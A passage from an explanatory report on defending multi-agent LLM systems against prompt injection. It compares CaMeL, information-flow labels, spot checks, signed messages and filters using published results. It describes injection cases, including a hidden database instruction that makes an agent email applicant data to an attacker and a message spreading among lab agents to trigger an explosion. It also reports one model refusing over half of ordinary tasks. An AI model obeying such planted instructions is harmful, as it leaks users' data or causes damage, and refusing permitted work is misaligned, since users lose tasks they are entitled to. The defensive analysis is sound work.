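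This protection can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three agents that all ran CaMeL. A user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator did not act on it because their planners never saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, and its planner added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

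Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into two parts: an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which it cannot read. The software refuses an instruction that includes anything derived from a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with 949 attacks per model and 97 ordinary tasks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
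|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| *Average* | *12.9%* | *67.6%* | *44.1%* | *35.5%* |

Using CaMeL in each agent cut the average attack success rate to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further drop in completed tasks from multi-CaMeL modest, but the two steps together nearly halved the number of completed tasks. In a second set of tasks, the average completion rate fell less, from 79.5% to 54.7%, and GPT-5.5's fell by only eight points. Claude Fable 5 refused over half of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, so the table understates its performance. On the tasks it accepted, multi-CaMeL lowered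 its success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The two strongest models lost the least under multi-CaMeL, but they also had little to gain from it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so it lost about 21 points with no measured benefit. The researchers warn against relying on that result, since attackers in a large public competition got past every leading model they faced. For a strong model, the reason to use multi-CaMeL is to protect against attacks that this test did not include.

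Most of the lost tasks failed because a planner has to write its whole program before it sees any data. It cannot add a step if an email later shows that one is needed. The same rigidity lets some unintentional errors through. In several runs, a subagent could not find data for the requested machine or period, so it returned data for a nearby one, and the orchestrator's program kept running.

Separation also does not remove false claims. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent has to read data to make a decision, so an attacker can influence the decision without disguising anything as a command. The guarantee applies only to systems where each agent has a single parent, and the current software can miss some indirect ways that untrusted data influences an instruction.

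### Limits on roles and on the movement of data

A role limit gives each agent only the tools that its job requires. A hijacked research agent with no access to payments cannot pay anyone, even if the attacker has completely fooled it. But it may still be able to ask a payment agent to pay, and the payment agent will see a request from a trusted peer. A developer therefore has to limit what each agent may request from the others as well as what it may do itself.

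Information-flow control extends this idea to data. Software labels a piece of data as secret or untrusted when it enters the system, copies the label to everything derived from it, and blocks actions not allowed for data with that label. If the researcher reads one untrusted web page, the software may label everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, including figures from the filing. The labels then spread to the analyst, the writer and the reviewer, until the system can hardly do anything without breaking a rule.

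Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by simulating tasks of 20 tool calls each. They counted the share of calls that a strict policy might block because they produced sensitive data or came after an agent had received some. With four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through an orchestrator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct connections. Using more agents reduced the spread, because each had its own memory, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped.

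No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove them. The simulation involved no language models, so it shows how labels move under fixed rules but not how much work a real system would lose. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two kinds of exception. "Endorsement" lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and "declassification" releases restricted data. Each exception requires somebody to decide in advance when to trust the data.

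### Random spot checks

A spot check compares a message with its source whether or not the message looks wrong. Suppose the software picks 5% of the researcher's messages at random and a person compares them with the filing. If 20 of 1,000 messages contained errors, the person would check 50 messages and find one error on average. By the earlier cost rule, if checking every message isn't worthwhile, checking 5% of them isn't either, unless the developer learns something from the results.

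Checking random messages lets the developer estimate the sender's error rate, which is needed for the cost rule. If 150 random messages contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 2%, because a sender with a 2% error rate would get all 150 right only about 5% of the time. Triggers cannot provide this estimate because they miss errors that look normal.

Spot checks can also reveal that a reliable sender has become unreliable. If an attacker took over the researcher and falsified 30% of its messages, checking a random 5% of them would catch a false one after about 67 messages on average. But an attacker who needs to falsify only one payment instruction has a 95% chance of escaping detection, so every message that could cause a large loss needs to be checked.

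### Four defences against 14 routes

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a combination of defences on six agents that analysed company filings. They identified 14 routes by which planted text could make an agent act outside its role, and wrote 50 attacks for each. They ran the attacks on three models from 2024 and reported the highest success rate for each route. The agents' prompts already included instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

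The four defences were signed messages with a record of who had contributed to them, a filter at each agent's boundary, role limits, and a monitor for unusual patterns of communication. The filter checked each message's format and length and scanned it for instructions. The table shows attack success rates by entry point, and its last column is an average weighted by the number of routes.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool results (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's coordination (3) | All 14 |
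|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary filter | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Pattern monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced overall attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%, but their category figures average 3.2%. Individually, the filter had the largest effect. Role limits had the smallest effect on the average, although they stopped every attempt to use a forbidden tool. Most of the remaining successes presumably involved harm that an agent could do with its permitted tools.

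The result for signed messages is hard to believe. Paul and Nandy credit signatures with stopping a compromised agent from sending poisoned replies, but such an agent would sign those replies with its own valid key. Signatures also should not stop an agent from flooding a peer with text, a route that succeeded 28% of the time. Even if signatures had stopped every attack on the other three routes between agents, the average for the four would have been 7%, not 2.8%. And 2.8% of the 200 attacks, 50 on each route, is 5.6, which is not a whole number, so the paper must have calculated the figure in a way it does not explain.

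A determined attacker would also be harder to stop, because Paul and Nandy refined their attacks to get past the agents' prompts but not the new defences. The study is therefore better evidence for combining several kinds of defence than for any particular percentage.

Together, the four defences added 0.225 seconds to a 4.8-second job. The paper gives no figure for completed tasks, but the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless inputs. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, about 30% of harmless jobs would have at least one message flagged.

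### The price in cooperation and completed work

Resistance to attack can make agents less cooperative. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. The researchers sent one agent a malicious message meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion, and the message often spread from agent to agent in new wording. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how many the agents followed. The results are averaged over five OpenAI models from 2024.

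| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Told to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Told to counteract their spread as well | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing an attack | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions worked like a general warning to human judges. With them, one version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 92% to 17–26%. The false memories, which Peigné and colleagues call vaccines, gave similar protection with no measurable loss of cooperation. An example of an attack may teach a model what to refuse, while a general warning only makes it refuse more. However, the tests measured cooperation narrowly, by whether agents followed odd but harmless instructions,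 and all four defences still relied on the agent's own judgement.

Defences outside the model have a price too, and it varies widely:

- *SPILLWAY* (2026) presents a defence for single agents that stopped every attack within its scope and kept 97% of the agents' normal usefulness. The attacks followed a standard template.
- *CT0* (2026) reports that a guard model, which inspected tool results and proposed actions, cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64. It also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32.
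- In *INFUSE* (2026), a system of privilege limits called Progent reduced a measure of usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. A simplified gate based on CaMeL cost less but hardly changed the success of attacks. The paper limits both findings to its own adaptations.

The base rate of attacks matters here as much as the base rate of lies does in lie detection. The guard in *CT0* prevented about 19 successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks and lost about 31 of every 100 ordinary tasks. If one task in 100 were under attack, the guard would be justified only if a successful attack did at least about 167 times as much harm as a lost task.

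### The filing pipeline with every safeguard in place

A developer could apply all of these measures to the four agents that turn a company filing into a report:

| What goes wrong | Safeguard that helps | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters the researcher's message | Signature | An outsider hijacks the researcher, which signs the message |
| A web page tells the researcher to leave out a loan | Separation of instructions and data | The page falsely states that the company has repaid the loan |
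| A hijacked analyst tries to email the data to a stranger | Role limits | The analyst reports false ratios, which is within its role |
| The researcher omits the user's condition about discontinued operations | Structured handoff that includes the original request | The analyst reads the condition and misapplies it |
| The writer invents supply chain disruptions | A required source for every claim | The writer cites a passage that does not support the claim |
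| The researcher misreads the cost figure | Spot check | The figure is not in the sample |

Suppose the researcher again writes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The message has a valid signature, the amount fits the field, and the reviewer receives the figure along with the page cited as its source. Every safeguard has worked as designed, but the report is still wrong unless this message is in the spot check.

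The error is now much easier to find, because a program with access to the filing can open the cited page and compare the two numbers. A gate that did this for every figure would catch the misreading. It might not catch the error if a researcher correctly copied the previous year's costs but entered them under the current year, because the number would match the page. To catch that, the program would also have to read the number's column heading.
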